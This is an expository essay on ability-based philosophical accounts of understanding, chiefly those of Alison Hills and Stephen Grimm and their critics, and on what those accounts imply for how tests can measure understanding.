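# Ability-based accounts of understanding and what they imply for measuring it

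## Understanding, knowledge and abilities: the terms of the question

Ability-based accounts of understanding, found in epistemology and the philosophy of science, hold that to understand something is, at least in part, to be able to explain it, draw conclusions from it, or say what would happen if it were different. The philosophers Alison Hills, Stephen Grimm and Henk de Regt have each developed such an account in response to an older view, with roots in Aristotle, that understanding why something happened is simply knowing its cause. The dispute matters for assessment because examiners usually measure understanding by setting questions, and an ability extends to far more questions than anyone can set.

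A standard example comes from Duncan Pritchard's *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value* (2009). A house burns down while the family is out. When they return, the young son asks the fire chief why it burned down, and the chief tells him that the wiring was faulty. The boy believes him, and since the chief is a reliable source, the boy now seems to know that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. Pritchard holds that the boy knows why the house burned down but does not understand why, because he has no conception of how faulty wiring might start a fire. If asked what would have prevented the fire, the boy could only repeat what the chief told him.

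The boy knows *that* the house burned down, because he can see the ruins. He also knows *why* it burned down, at least in the thin sense that he has a true belief about the cause from someone trustworthy. Pritchard denies that he has *understanding why*, which is understanding the reason or cause of a fact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes this from understanding a whole subject, such as politics, and from understanding words. Most of the argument about the house fire concerns understanding why. Nearly everyone agrees that understanding why requires the truth. If the boy blamed an arsonist, he would not understand why the house burned down, however coherent his explanation was.

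Ordinary language gives some support to the distinction. In *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, Michael Hannon reports evidence that Hills gathered from other languages. French has both *je sais pourquoi* and *je comprends pourquoi*, German has a matching pair, and Russian, Hebrew, Danish and Irish also make the distinction. Hannon calls this evidence only suggestive, which seems right, since a language can have two words for one thing.

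### What the boy lacks

The missing element is usually called *grasping*, a placeholder for whatever relation to an explanation a person needs, beyond believing it, in order to understand. Ability theorists take grasping to consist of things the person can do. On their view, the boy fails to understand because he can do nothing with the chief's explanation except pass it on.

Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, doubts that the case is as clear as it looks. Suppose the boy does a little more than assent, and sees that the house would still be standing if the wires had been sound. Unlike the chief, he cannot say what it was about the wires that started the fire. Grimm thinks the boy then has some understanding and the chief has more. He compares them to a cook and a chemist. A cook whose eyes water over an onion understands why they are watering (it's the onion, not the time of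 day). A chemist who knows about the sulfur compounds understands it better, and can predict that another vegetable containing them would have the same effect. If only the chemist's account counted as understanding, one could ask why physics shouldn't be required too, and most everyday understanding would no longer count.

Grimm also questions whether a boy with no idea how wiring and fire are related really knows the cause. The boy may merely be repeating the words, or he may believe only that whatever the fire chief just said is true, which is a belief about the chief rather than the wiring. In either case he lacks knowledge as well as understanding, so the example does not show that someone can have knowledge without understanding.

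This second doubt is hard to dismiss, but it matters less than it may seem. On either reading, the boy correctly answers the question "Why did the house burn down?" and may still understand almost nothing about the fire, so an examiner who asked only that question could not tell him from the chief.

Some philosophers think that a person can also understand without knowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) includes a variant of the fire case in which every available source but one gives a plausible but false account of the cause, and the inquirer happens to consult the accurate one. Pritchard and Hills hold that she understands why the house burned down but does not know why, because she could so easily have ended up with a false belief. Hannon discusses Daniel Wilkenfeld's case about belief, in which an expert correctly works out that failed O-rings destroyed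 the space shuttle Challenger. A cover-up then lowers his confidence to about 30 per cent, but he keeps his detailed model of how the failure would produce the explosion. Wilkenfeld says that the expert still understands why the shuttle exploded. Hannon replies that, if asked for the cause, the expert would give the wrong one or say that he didn't understand it, which would be odd for someone who understands.

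Intuitions about such cases vary, and it would be a mistake to rely heavily on them. Whether understanding is a kind of knowledge is also a separate question from whether it involves abilities. Grimm answers yes to both. He holds that fully knowing a cause means seeing how a change in it would change the effect, and that someone who sees this can typically answer a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

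### The feeling and the ability

Philosophers of science were long wary of the notion of understanding. The usual example is Carl Hempel, whose theory of explanation dominated the field in the mid-twentieth century. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim took explaining to mean answering the question "why?" rather than only the question "what?". On Hempel's theory, an explanation is an argument whose premises include a general law and whose conclusion describes the thing to be explained. For example, this baby has Down's syndrome because her cells have three copies of chromosome 21, and any infant whose cells have three copies has Down's syndrome. Whether an explanation leaves a listener with understanding depends on the listener, but whether it is a good explanation does not, just as the validity of a proof does not depend on who hears it. So in *Aspects of Scientific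 Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, Hempel assigned phrases like "realm of understanding" to the psychology or pragmatics of explanation and kept them out of its logic.

Another reason for Hempel's caution was that bad explanations satisfy people too. An answer, such as a conspiracy theory, can give the questioner what he called "a sense of having attained some understanding" and still have no bearing on anything science could test.

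*Hempel on scientific understanding* (Hu, 2021) collects passages in which Hempel states that scientific explanation aims at understanding. By this he meant seeing a phenomenon as an instance of a general pattern and so having reason to expect it, not the feeling of familiarity, which he distrusted. Hu adds that Hempel could have said, though he never did, that grasping a law means being able to apply it in various contexts. That view would have put him quite close to the ability theorists.

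Still, many of his readers concluded that understanding was not their concern. Friedman (1974) objected that a theory of explanation should specify what about an explanation makes the world more intelligible. He also pointed out that something can have a psychological element without being merely subjective. Knowledge has such an element, since a person must believe what she knows. But the suspicion persisted. In 2002 J. D. Trout called understanding irrelevant to epistemology, if not dangerous, and de Regt (2004) responded in *Discussion note*.

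De Regt responded by separating the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, arguing that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient. A physicist may use a theory fluently without feeling any insight, and a crank may have that feeling without understanding anything. Experiments on how far people overestimate their own understanding also support the distinction. A person's abilities are an attractive alternative to the feeling as a mark of understanding, because other people can check them. Hempel objected that the sense of having understood is no guide to whether an explanation can survive an objective test. His objection has much less force against the claim that a mechanic can predict what an engine will do.

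### Dispositions, abilities and manifestations

A *disposition* is a property defined by what its bearer would do under given conditions. A wine glass is fragile because it would break if someone knocked it off a table, and it is fragile even if it stays in a cupboard and never breaks. If it does fall and shatter, that event is a *manifestation* of its fragility. An object can also break without being fragile, as a sturdy glass would if someone hit it with a sledgehammer. Philosophers have also devised cases in which something hides a disposition or imitates it.

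An *ability* is a power to succeed at a kind of task across a range of circumstances. Like fragility, it can't be observed directly and persists when it isn't being manifested. A person keeps an ability while she is asleep or busy with something else, and other people observe only particular successes. A correct answer to an exam question manifests an ability if the ability produced it, but an answer that came from a lucky guess or a memorized sentence only appears to.

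The comparison with glass fails in one respect that matters a good deal for testing. Fragility shows itself in more or less one way, but Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that many dispositions show themselves in indefinitely many ways. A hard object resists denting, makes a sharp sound when tapped, hurts the person who walks into it, and so on. Ryle thought that knowing how to do something is like hardness in this respect, and unlike a reflex or a mere habit.

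Being able to explain a fire is a good example of what he had in mind. The fire chief might exercise this ability by telling an insurer what failed, drawing the circuit for an apprentice, spotting the wrong step in a colleague's report, or walking through the house next door and pointing to the socket likely to fail next. These performances have little in common on the surface, and none of them is the single manifestation of being able to explain. The Stanford entry makes a related point with a car mechanic who can make sense of unfamiliar engines and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. Someone who could do this only with the engines in the training manual would not seem to understand engines, or not very well.

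Some philosophers do not think that abilities set understanding apart. Emily Sullivan argues that ordinary knowledge already requires them. On her view, a driver knows that a traffic light is red only if she would also have got the colour right had it been slightly different. Kareem Khalifa accepts that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", since scientists exercise them whenever they test one explanation against another. Both philosophers object to the idea that understanding needs some unusual power of mind, but neither denies that abilities are involved. If Sullivan is right, the difficulty about measurement extends to some knowledge.

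### The measurement problem

The difficulty can be stated as a short argument. In this argument, an *optimizer* is any process that changes a test-taker to raise its score, such as drilling a student or training a model.

1. To understand why something is so is to have a certain ability, or several.
2. Such an ability covers indefinitely many possible questions.
3. A test contains only finitely many questions.
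4. An optimizer can raise the score on those questions alone.
5. So a high score need not show understanding.

The boy and the fire chief are the simplest case of a good score without understanding. The test has one question, and a single sentence from the chief is enough for the boy to get full marks. This shows only that a score need not reflect understanding, but it may still be good evidence of understanding in most cases.

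Hills, Grimm and de Regt accept step 1, that understanding is an ability, but disagree about which abilities matter. Hills lists six, which she together calls "cognitive control". Grimm stresses the ability to anticipate how a change in one thing would change another, and de Regt stresses the skill of using a theory. Some critics reject the step as it stands and say that understanding is the underlying state that produces the abilities. If they are right, there may be ways to look for that state other than asking questions.

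Step 2 raises the issue of the *domain*, the range of questions over which someone claims the ability. "Indefinitely many" is vague, and anyone who proposes to score understanding by the questions a person can answer has to make it precise by specifying which questions belong to the domain and whether some count for more than others.

It is beyond dispute that tests are finite (step 3), but people disagree about how much this matters. A doctor can test a small tube of blood and reasonably draw a conclusion about all of the patient's blood. Whether a handful of answers can represent an open-ended ability in the same way is a question about sampling, and it arises even when nobody has prepared for the test.

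Step 4 adds the preparation, and the key word in it is "alone". If the only way to get the boy to answer correctly were to teach him about wiring, his score and his understanding would rise together, but if he can do it by learning a sentence, his score can rise without his understanding. How well this works depends largely on whether the test is *fixed*, with questions settled before the preparation begins, or *fresh*, with questions the examiner draws or invents after it ends. A boy who has learned one sentence will do well on a fixed test and badly on a fresh one, unless the new questions happen to have the same answer.

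## Alison Hills: understanding why as cognitive control

The boy who has learned one sentence about faulty wiring can answer one question about the fire. In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills tries to explain what more someone like him would need in order to understand why it happened. She starts with the literal sense of "grasp". Someone holding a ball controls it and can turn it over, throw it or hand it to a friend. Hills thinks that a person who grasps an explanation has similar control over the connection between a fact and the reason for it, but manipulates that connection in thought. She calls this *cognitive control*.

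She divides it into six abilities. Let *p* stand for some fact and *q* for the reason why *p* is so. According to Hills, someone who understands why *p* can:

1. follow an explanation of why *p* that someone else gives;
2. explain why *p* in her own words;
3. conclude from *q* that *p*, or that *p* is probably true;
4. conclude from *q′* that *p′*, or that *p′* is probably true, where *p′* and *q′* are similar to *p* and *q* but not identical to them;
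5. supply the right explanation, *q*, when she learns that *p*;
6. supply the right explanation, *q′*, when she learns that *p′*.

Hills first published this list in a 2009 article, *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, where she applied it only to moral understanding. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, quotes her as saying there that the abilities are "individually necessary". Hills also suspected that the six together are enough if *p* is true and *q* really is why *p*, though she allowed that understanding might require other abilities too. As Sliwa reads her, the abilities make up moral understanding rather than merely result from it.

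One of Hills's examples is understanding why it is right to give to charity. Suppose the reason is that a gift relieves serious need and costs the giver little. An examiner could then write one question for each ability.

| Ability | Test question |
|---|---|
| Follow an explanation | "Your money buys a mosquito net for a child who has none, and you will hardly miss it." Which part of this explanation would fail if the nets never arrived? |
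| Explain in one's own words | How would you explain to a ten-year-old why giving to charity is right? |
| Infer *p* from *q* | A gift to charity would relieve serious need and cost the giver little. Would it be right to give? |
| Infer *p′* from *q′* | A flood has cut off a village's water. A healthy passer-by with an hour to spare could carry some there. What should she do? |
| Given *p*, supply *q* | Giving to charity is right. Why? |
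| Given *p′*, supply *q′* | An off-duty nurse was right to stop at a road accident. Why? |

A pupil who memorized "it helps people who badly need it and costs you little" could answer "Why is giving to charity right?" and easily infer from that reason that giving is right. With a few words changed, the sentence would also work as an explanation for a ten-year-old. The flood and the accident are harder to prepare for, because there is nothing in her sentence about water or nurses. She has to see that an hour of someone's time can play the same part as a sum of money.

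### Similar cases

An examiner could replace the flood and the accident with endlessly many other cases. Some open-endedness comes from requiring a person to explain something in her own words, since she might have to explain it to a child, an economist or a sceptic. But most of it comes from *p′* and *q′*, and Hills doesn't say how similar these must be to *p* and *q*. Any two acts are alike in some respects. Giving blood, lending a neighbour a ladder, donating a kidney and voting for more foreign aid all resemble giving to charity, and someone who understands why charity is right might be unsure about at least one of them.

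Anyone turning the list into a test must therefore decide which similarities between cases matter. A natural rule is to keep the features the explanation cites, here serious need and small sacrifice, and vary everything else. Carrying water then counts as similar to giving money, and a pupil who hesitates only because no money changes hands has not understood the explanation. This rule works only once the examiner has settled how general the explanation is. If charity is right because it saves lives, lending a ladder is not a similar case. But if charity is right because it does more good than harm, almost every right action is similar to it, and the test would cover ethics in general.

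The examiner also has to decide whether to include cases in which the reason is missing or something outweighs it. A pupil who approves of every act that sounds kind will judge the flood and accident cases correctly. To tell her apart from someone who understands, the examiner needs cases such as a charity whose director pockets the donations, or a donor who would have to go without her own insulin. But sensible people disagree about some of these cases, such as whether a healthy person ought to give a kidney to a stranger. An examiner who includes that question must either pick an answer or mark the reasoning instead.

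Two examiners could therefore follow Hills's list faithfully, draw the line in different places, and measure different abilities under the same name. This doesn't show that her account is wrong, since many useful concepts have vague boundaries.

Hills can accept some of the vagueness because she thinks that understanding why comes in degrees. One person can follow only simple explanations of why charity is right and handle only cases close to home, while another can also handle foreign aid and dishonest directors. Hills therefore doesn't need to say exactly where understanding begins, though an examiner who has to pass or fail people must still set a pass mark. Sliwa suggests that context sets the standard. She can reasonably claim at a dinner with other philosophers that she understands why smoking causes lung cancer, but the claim is less reasonable at a convention of lung specialists.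 If Sliwa is right, the proper pass mark depends on what the test is for.

Hills remarks that one tests whether someone understands by asking a series of what-if questions. About a gift of money, one might ask whether it would still be right if the money never reached anyone, if the donor needed it for her own child's medicine, or if the people it helped lived in another country. The series matters because a single answer is only one manifestation of the ability. It also helps if the right answers vary. The verdict on the gift should change if the money is lost on the way but not if it is sent abroad, so a pupil who says "it would still be right" every time will soon show that she doesn't understand.

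She also allows that someone may understand and yet be unable to exercise the abilities on a particular occasion. An exhausted candidate may fail to explain something she explained well the day before. Misleading information can have a similar effect. In one of Sliwa's examples, people who have heard false reports about how the death penalty works and whom it deters fail to see why it is wrong, although they would see it if they had accurate reports. A wrong answer is therefore no more conclusive than a right one. But Sliwa points out that a newborn who could learn English cannot yet speak it. Similarly, an examiner may make allowances for a candidate who panics but not for one who would understand after another term of lessons.

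### Luck, defeated evidence and testimony

The abilities explain why Hills thinks luck can rule out knowledge but not understanding, as with the inquirer who found the one accurate account of the fire. In an example from her 2009 article, a school receives wildly inaccurate history textbooks, and one pupil happens to have the only accurate copy. The pupil reads that Stalin was responsible for the deaths of millions and concludes that he was evil. Hills denies that the pupil knows why Stalin was evil. But the pupil has the right reason, can draw the right conclusion from it, and can do the same in similar cases, so Hills says she understands why he was evil.

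Hills makes a parallel argument about defeated evidence, evidence that a person later gets reason to distrust. Suppose a teacher mistakenly tells the pupil that her copy is one of the bad ones. On a common view, she no longer knows what she read, even if she goes on believing it. But she is still just as able to see how mass killing bears on whether someone is evil, so on Hills's account she can still understand why Stalin was evil.

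Sliwa replies by distinguishing the capacity for moral understanding from particular instances of it, just as colour vision differs from seeing that this apple is red. Someone can use a capacity and form a true belief without achieving an instance. Suppose someone sees a box painted to look like a red apple and believes that there is a red apple in front of her. By chance, there is one hidden inside the box. She has used her eyes and her belief is true, but she has not seen that there is an apple there. Sliwa thinks the lucky pupil is in the same position. The pupil has the capacity for moral understanding, which is why people are tempted to say that she understands, but she does not understand why Stalin was evil. Sliwa treats the case of defeated evidence the same way, and adds that philosophers disagree about whether misleading evidence can destroy knowledge at all.

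Sliwa also appeals to how people talk. "I understand why Stalin was evil, and I don't know why Stalin was evil" sounds like a contradiction. Hills agrees that it sounds odd, but says that it is "merely an unusual thing to hear". Sliwa answers that unusual sentences don't generally sound odd in this way, and gives the example "The queen wears a hat made of pickles". She cites experiments by Daniel Wilkenfeld, Dillon Plunkett and Tania Lombrozo, who found no evidence that people are more willing to attribute understanding than knowledge in cases of luck. On ordinary usage, Sliwa's argument seems stronger. The dispute makes little difference to an examiner, because the lucky pupil will give the same answers as a classmate whose books are all reliable, and Hills and Sliwa agree that the pupil has the capacity.

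The argument about testimony matters more for teaching and testing. In Hills's example, Mary, who has thought a lot about vegetarianism, tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. If this is true and Eleanor believes it, Hills says, Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong, but she cannot say what follows for animals raised in better conditions, or for fish. Mary has passed on the reason but not the abilities. Hills concludes that testimony is a good source of knowledge but not usually a good way to acquire moral understanding.

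Perhaps Mary has not told Eleanor enough. Sliwa quotes Grimm's reply that a student can accept every step of a proof, and every further explanation of each step, on a teacher's word and still not see how the theorem depends on any of it. Sliwa thinks Grimm overestimates how much knowledge the student has gained. What people learn from a sentence depends on which possibilities they can already tell apart. When a doctor says that a friend died of small cell carcinoma of the lung, a layperson can rule out a car crash and a heart attack. Another doctor who hears the same words can also rule out large cell carcinoma, which the layperson has never heard of. So Eleanor might come to understand after several weeks of conversation with Mary, once she knows how farmers keep and kill animals.

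Sliwa goes further and argues that people need not draw the crucial inference for themselves. In Sliwa's example, Samir dislikes his best friend's new boyfriend. He can see why honesty would matter and why it might hurt his friend and damage their friendship. But he can't weigh these considerations, so he asks someone whose judgment he trusts, who tells him that the reasons for honesty are weightier. Sliwa says that Samir now understands why he should tell the truth. Hills need not disagree. Her account implies that whether he understands depends on whether the advice has left him able to handle similar questions without asking again each time.

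### Why the history of an ability does not matter

Hills's treatment of luck matters for measurement because it implies that a person who has the six abilities understands, however she got them. Suppose a teacher drills a class on hundreds of questions about charity, floods and accidents until the pupils can explain the answers, spot a dishonest charity, and deal with cases that neither they nor the teacher has met before. On Hills's account, the pupils understand why giving to charity is right, just as they would if they had worked it out for themselves, even if they cared only about their marks.

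Pupils who really have all six abilities understand, even if they acquired them through drilling for a test, because an ability's history is no part of what the ability is. People often dismiss a good result because the candidate was only drilled, and this can be a fair objection to the result as evidence. A teacher who drills pupils on the six questions in the table may have given them six answers and little or no ability, so an examiner who knows about the drilling should be less impressed by full marks on those same questions.

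If Sliwa is right that understanding why requires knowledge, how someone acquired a belief matters a little more, because a belief that is true only by luck is not knowledge. This makes no difference to the drilled class, because their teacher was reliable and so what they learned from her was not true by luck.

### Is the list too demanding?

Ordinary understanding may not require as much ability to handle new cases as Hills demands. Newman (2013), in *EMU and inference*, imagines telling his four-year-old daughter that an aeroplane stays up because the slower air under the wing presses harder than the faster air above it. She knows what the words mean, believes her father and can memorize the sentences. But she can only repeat them when he asks how a plane stays up, and she stares blankly when he asks about a hang-glider or a helicopter. He then imagines giving the same explanation to his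 philosophy students, who have forgotten most of their physics. They have some idea how a difference in pressure could hold a plane up, and they see that a hang-glider works on the same principle. They cannot say what would happen if the wing's area were doubled, but Newman holds that they still understand why planes stay up.

In that article, Newman argues against Khalifa, who thinks that knowing an explanation and reasoning in ordinary ways are enough for understanding. Khalifa complained in *EMU Defended* that Newman had attributed an overly restrictive view to him. The example is also a problem for Hills. If the plane with the larger wing counts as a similar case, the students lack two of her six abilities and so do not understand. That seems harsh, since most people understand many explanations that they could not use to solve a problem. In his later chapter *An Evidentialist Account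 of Explanatory Understanding*, Newman ties significant inferential abilities to a "more demanding sense" of understanding, which he distinguishes from merely understanding an explanation's content.

Hills can answer that the students understand to some degree, and would understand better if they could deal with the wing. Newman's example also partly supports her, because the hang-glider is a new case and the ability to handle it is a large part of what separates the students from the four-year-old. So Newman gives a reason to keep new cases close to the original, but no reason to drop them from the list altogether. Hills asks for "similar" cases but doesn't settle how close they must be.

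### Is the list too narrow?

Sliwa's main objection is that Hills has described the capacity for moral reasoning, which is only one part of moral understanding. Her example is Julie, who is honest, caring and kind, and who does the right thing in any situation because she responds to the features that make it right. Julie is bad at abstract cases and worse at explanations. If someone asks why she helped, she shrugs and says that it was just the right thing to do, or that it would have been unkind not to. Julie seems to lack moral understanding according to Hills's list, but Sliwa thinks she has a great deal of it.

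Sliwa instead takes moral understanding to be the ability to know right from wrong, or more exactly, to acquire moral knowledge when one has the relevant evidence. Reasoning is one way to exercise this ability, but people also use perception, imagination and their emotions, and someone who is weak in one of these may make up for it in another. *Idealization in Moral Understanding* points out that, on this account, a gut feeling that something is wrong can be an instance of moral understanding. Sliwa also notes that someone can have the abilities on Hills's list without much moral understanding. For example, some philosophers reason very well about fairness and equality but don't notice when women around them are treated unfairly.

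A defender of Hills might reply that Julie is a good person but a poor adviser, and that someone with real moral understanding could help others see what to do. Sliwa anticipates this reply with the example of a friend who is dreading a quarrelsome relative at a family reunion. The friend can ask herself how Julie would behave. She can also talk to Julie, who listens and asks who else will be there and how these arguments usually start. Julie's questions draw the friend's attention to things she had overlooked, and she leaves knowing what to do even though Julie never states a principle.

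This is a good answer, but it also makes Julie look less like a counterexample. Someone who picks out the relevant facts about the reunion has partly supplied the reason, even if she does so by asking questions. "It would be unkind not to help" is also an explanation, though a short one. Hills's account would be more plausible if it allowed people to show these abilities in ways other than giving long explanations.

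Sliwa's other main example is George Orwell, who described watching a hanging in Burma. On the way to the gallows, the prisoner stepped aside to avoid a puddle, and Orwell suddenly saw how wrong it was to cut short a healthy life. Sliwa argues that Orwell did not reason his way to this, and that Hills cannot explain how he came to understand it. But if it does not matter how someone acquired an ability, Hills need not say that Orwell reasoned his way there. Orwell only had to be able to give the explanation afterwards, which he did in his own words. The example is a stronger objection to the claim that people reach moral understanding only by reasoning than to the six abilities as a description of that understanding.

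A written exam would underrate Julie and overrate the philosophers, because its descriptions of each situation would already point out what matters. To find out whether Julie can tell right from wrong, an examiner would have to watch her in situations where nobody has pointed this out. The examiner would have just as many situations to choose from, since Sliwa has replaced one open-ended ability with another.

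### What moral understanding is of

Hills takes moral understanding to be understanding why some moral claim is true. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, argues that this is at best half of moral understanding. His example is a hedge fund manager who is thinking of buying the rights to a drug that many people desperately need, and then raising its price. The manager knows that this would be wrong, and can explain that it would be wrong because he could not justify it to the people who could no longer afford the drug. But he does not see why that should stop him. He concludes that he should do whatever makes the most money, so he raises the price.

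The manager could get full marks on a test made up of Hills's six kinds of question about why the price rise is wrong. Dishaw says that he still fails to understand how the wrongness of the plan bears on what to do. To show that the manager is not merely greedy, Dishaw compares him with a weak-willed manager, who concludes that he should not raise the price and then does it anyway. The weak-willed manager's fault is only in his motivation, whereas the original manager makes a mistake in his thinking, because he never draws that conclusion. To tell the two apart, an examiner would have to add a question such as "So what should you do?" and rely on the managers to answer honestly.

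Someone might also object that a man who sees no reason to avoid wrongdoing cannot know what "wrong" means, and therefore cannot understand why anything is wrong. Dishaw thinks this sets too high a standard for understanding. Noor might wrongly believe that a married man who hasn't spoken to his wife for over a month is a bachelor. She could still understand why her brother, who is irascible and plays video games all day, is a bachelor, because her mistake has nothing to do with the explanation. Dishaw argues that the manager's mistake about wrongness is likewise irrelevant to why the price rise is wrong.

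Dishaw's other cases show the opposite problem. Anna, a journalist about to travel to a dangerous area, sees that keeping this from her family would mean lying to them, and that telling them would mean sleepless nights for her parents. She decides to lie. Suppose that she is wrong and ought to tell the truth. She cannot understand why lying is right, because it isn't, and she doesn't understand why telling the truth is right, because she doesn't believe that it is. Yet she has seen the considerations that matter and given each some weight. Defenders of Hills could say that Anna at least understands why lying to her family is wrong in one respect. Dishaw answers with a version of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who is torn between joining the French Resistance and staying with his grieving mother. The student has no such partial verdicts in mind. He feels the pull of both duties but chooses wrongly,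 and Dishaw thinks that he too has some moral understanding.

Dishaw accepts that understanding why something is wrong is a kind of moral understanding, so his argument supplements Hills's account rather than refuting it. He proposes that people also understand how a consideration counts for or against an action, and that this involves a disposition to use the consideration well when deciding what to do. They can have this understanding without being able to explain it. For example, a woman might remember that she promised to help a friend move and start wondering what to wear for carrying furniture. She understands how her promise bears on her plans, even if she has no idea why promises bind. An examiner would give Anna no credit if only final verdicts counted, and would give this woman none if only explanations did.

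## Stephen Grimm: grasping how things depend on one another

Stephen Grimm, a philosopher at Fordham University, starts with what a person understands, whereas Hills starts with what that person can do. Grimm thinks that people understand how things depend on one another, and that grasping a dependence means being able to say what would happen if one of those things were different. Hills lists six abilities, but Grimm's account relies mainly on this one, and in simple cases we can count the questions it lets a person answer.

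The idea goes back to Grimm's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal* (2005). He argued that people ask why something is so because they think it might have been otherwise and want to know what the difference depends on. A person could learn this from a friend without understanding it, so Grimm added that she must grasp the dependence, which means manipulating it in thought and anticipating how a change in one thing would change another. He thought that people have a special capacity for this, including astrologers and conspiracy theorists, who "see" all sorts of connections that aren't there. Grimm concluded that the capacity is only "conditionally reliable", because a person's existing beliefs largely determine whether it finds a real dependence.

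### Is understanding a kind of knowledge?

When Grimm began writing about understanding, philosophers of science mostly assumed that it is a kind of knowledge, but the epistemologists who had studied it most closely denied this. In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, Grimm (2006) defended the assumption against two of these epistemologists, Linda Zagzebski and Jonathan Kvanvig.

Zagzebski held that understanding is transparent, meaning that anyone who understands something also understands that she does. Grimm replied with an example. You find your refrigerator warm inside, notice that the cord is unplugged, and think you understand why it stopped. But perhaps a short circuit had already broken it, and somebody then pulled out the plug for fear of fire. In that case you don't understand why it stopped, although it seems to you exactly as if you did.

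Kvanvig held that once a person has true beliefs and sees how they fit together, it doesn't matter how she got them. In his example, a reader picks up an accurate book about the Comanches' dominance of the southern plains of North America, when most of the other books within reach are full of errors. Kvanvig says she understands why the Comanches dominated the plains but doesn't know why, much as Hills says of the pupil with the one accurate textbook.

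Grimm thinks this example conflates two cases. If the author invented everything and got it right by a fluke, neither the author nor the reader understands the Comanches' success. If the author was a careful historian and only the other books are bad, the reader may well understand it, but then she may well know it too. Grimm borrows a case from John Hawthorne, who imagines giving six children one book each, only one of which names the right capital of Austria. Each child memorizes what their book says. When Hawthorne asks people which child knows the capital, they pick the one who read "Vienna", even though that child got the right book by luck. But if the reader of the Comanche book had already believed twenty books of lies on other subjects, people would hesitate to say that she knows, and Grimm thinks they would hesitate just as much to say that she understands.

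His other example is more useful for thinking about tests. A blacksmith likes to heat his anvil until the chestnuts on it burst, and he times his hammer to touch each one just as it bursts. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the hammer does shatter the chestnut. Becky, a passerby, concludes that the hammer broke it. She is right, but on the other 99 occasions out of 100 she would have concluded the same thing and been wrong. Grimm says that she doesn't understand why the chestnut shattered.

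The reader with the good book can go on answering questions about the Comanches correctly, so an examiner would never notice that she had been lucky. Becky was also lucky, but she will give a wrong answer as soon as the examiner asks what would happen to tomorrow's chestnut if the blacksmith held back his hammer. Lucky beliefs are much easier to detect when they don't come with a working ability.

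Grimm's view of luck has changed over time. In his 2010 entry on understanding for *The Routledge Companion to Epistemology*, he points out that if Paul learned to fix computers through a stroke of luck, Paul still knows how to fix them. He suggests that understanding might tolerate luck in the same way and still be a kind of knowledge. In his 2014 paper on knowledge of causes, he leans towards this answer, though he admits that he finds the question hard. A year later he again insisted on a reliable source, and denied that anyone could come to understand the world by reading animal entrails that happened to be right. Throughout, he maintains that any luck that rules out knowledge also rules out understanding, and vice versa.

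### What assent leaves out

If understanding is a kind of knowledge, it should involve belief, and believing something seems to mean accepting it as true. Grimm saw that this was a problem for his own view. He imagines getting into his 1991 Volkswagen and finding all the gauges dead. His mechanic blames a bad ignition switch. Grimm believes him, with good reason, but has no idea how a bad switch could have this effect. Like the student who takes every step of a proof on trust, he would not understand any better if he merely accepted more facts.

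Someone who understands the gauges must be able to say what would have happened to them if the switch, or something else, had been different. Grimm takes this idea from the philosopher James Woodward, who connects explanation with what-if questions. He also likes Brian Skyrms's image, in which a person who grasps a connection can tell that wiggling one variable would make another wiggle. Understanding can still be belief on Grimm's account, because he holds that some beliefs are "thicker" than others. A thin belief is bare assent, while a thick one also includes a grasp of how one thing depends on another.

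In the 2014 paper, Grimm explains the difference with arithmetic. Someone who trusts a calculator knows that 207 + 86 = 293, but not in the way she would if she had worked it out, because she hasn't seen that the sum could not be anything else. Telling her "and that's necessarily true" doesn't help, since she could take that on trust too. He says we can likewise know a cause in two ways, either by accepting a sentence with "because" in it from a reliable source or by seeing how the effect depends on the cause.

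A person can even know all the facts and miss how they depend on one another. In another of Grimm's examples, a father knows that his son has just eaten peanuts, has come out in hives, and is struggling to breathe, but he may not connect the peanuts with the reaction. He would then do well on test questions about each separate fact, but badly on a question about what would have happened if the boy had eaten an apple instead.

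Grimm uses the word "cause" broadly. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow. Her widowhood depended on his death, but his death didn't bring it about the way a knee knocks over a cup. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim, from whom Grimm takes the example, counts this as dependence without causation. Moral cases can work the same way. If eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms, its wrongness depends on their suffering, although the suffering doesn't physically cause it. Hills's examples therefore fit Grimm's account too.

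Grimm gives his clearest account of grasping a dependence in the 2010 entry. Hills compares grasping an explanation to holding a ball. Grimm notes that people also grasp levers, and that someone can move a simple lever back and forth to see which other parts move and which stay still. Grasping a dependence is doing this in the mind. Suppose a customer in a coffee shop sees a woman's knee bump her table and her coffee spill. If he understands why it spilled, he can say what would have happened if her knee had hit the table harder or missed it, or if she had struck the table with her fist.

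A shaman in the corner of the same coffee shop thinks that the cup spilled because he willed it to. He too can answer what-if questions, and says that the coffee would still be in the cup if he hadn't willed it to spill. His story fits everything else he believes, because people have always humoured him about his powers. Grimm says that the shaman has "subjective understanding" but not "objective understanding", since the dependence that he grasps doesn't exist. Ready and consistent answers wouldn't distinguish the shaman from the other customer, so an examiner would have to mark their answers against what actually happens when knees hit tables.

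### Maps with moving parts

*Understanding and Transparency* (Grimm 2015, published in 2017) uses a kind of diagram to describe what people grasp. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues call it a causal map, and the Stanford Encyclopedia also uses the name *dependence map*. It represents things that can vary, with an arrow from one to another wherever a change in the first would change the second. A map of the spilled coffee might include the knee, the time of day, the music, the colour of the cup and the spill, with a single arrow from the knee to the spill. The missing arrows matter too, because someone who thought the music might have caused the spill wouldn't understand why the coffee spilled.

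Grimm sees understanding a whole subject as the same kind of thing as understanding why a cup spilled, but it takes a bigger map. A person who understands the US House of Representatives has a map of, for example, what it takes for a bill to become law, how members form committees, and who may speak and when.

Grimm calls these maps "mobile". The knee on the map is a variable that could have the value "bumped" or "didn't bump", rather than just a knee that hit the table. A person could accept the map on an expert's word and still be unable to use it. To gain understanding from it, Grimm says, her mind has to be mobile too, meaning that she must be able to change the value of one variable and anticipate which of the others would change.

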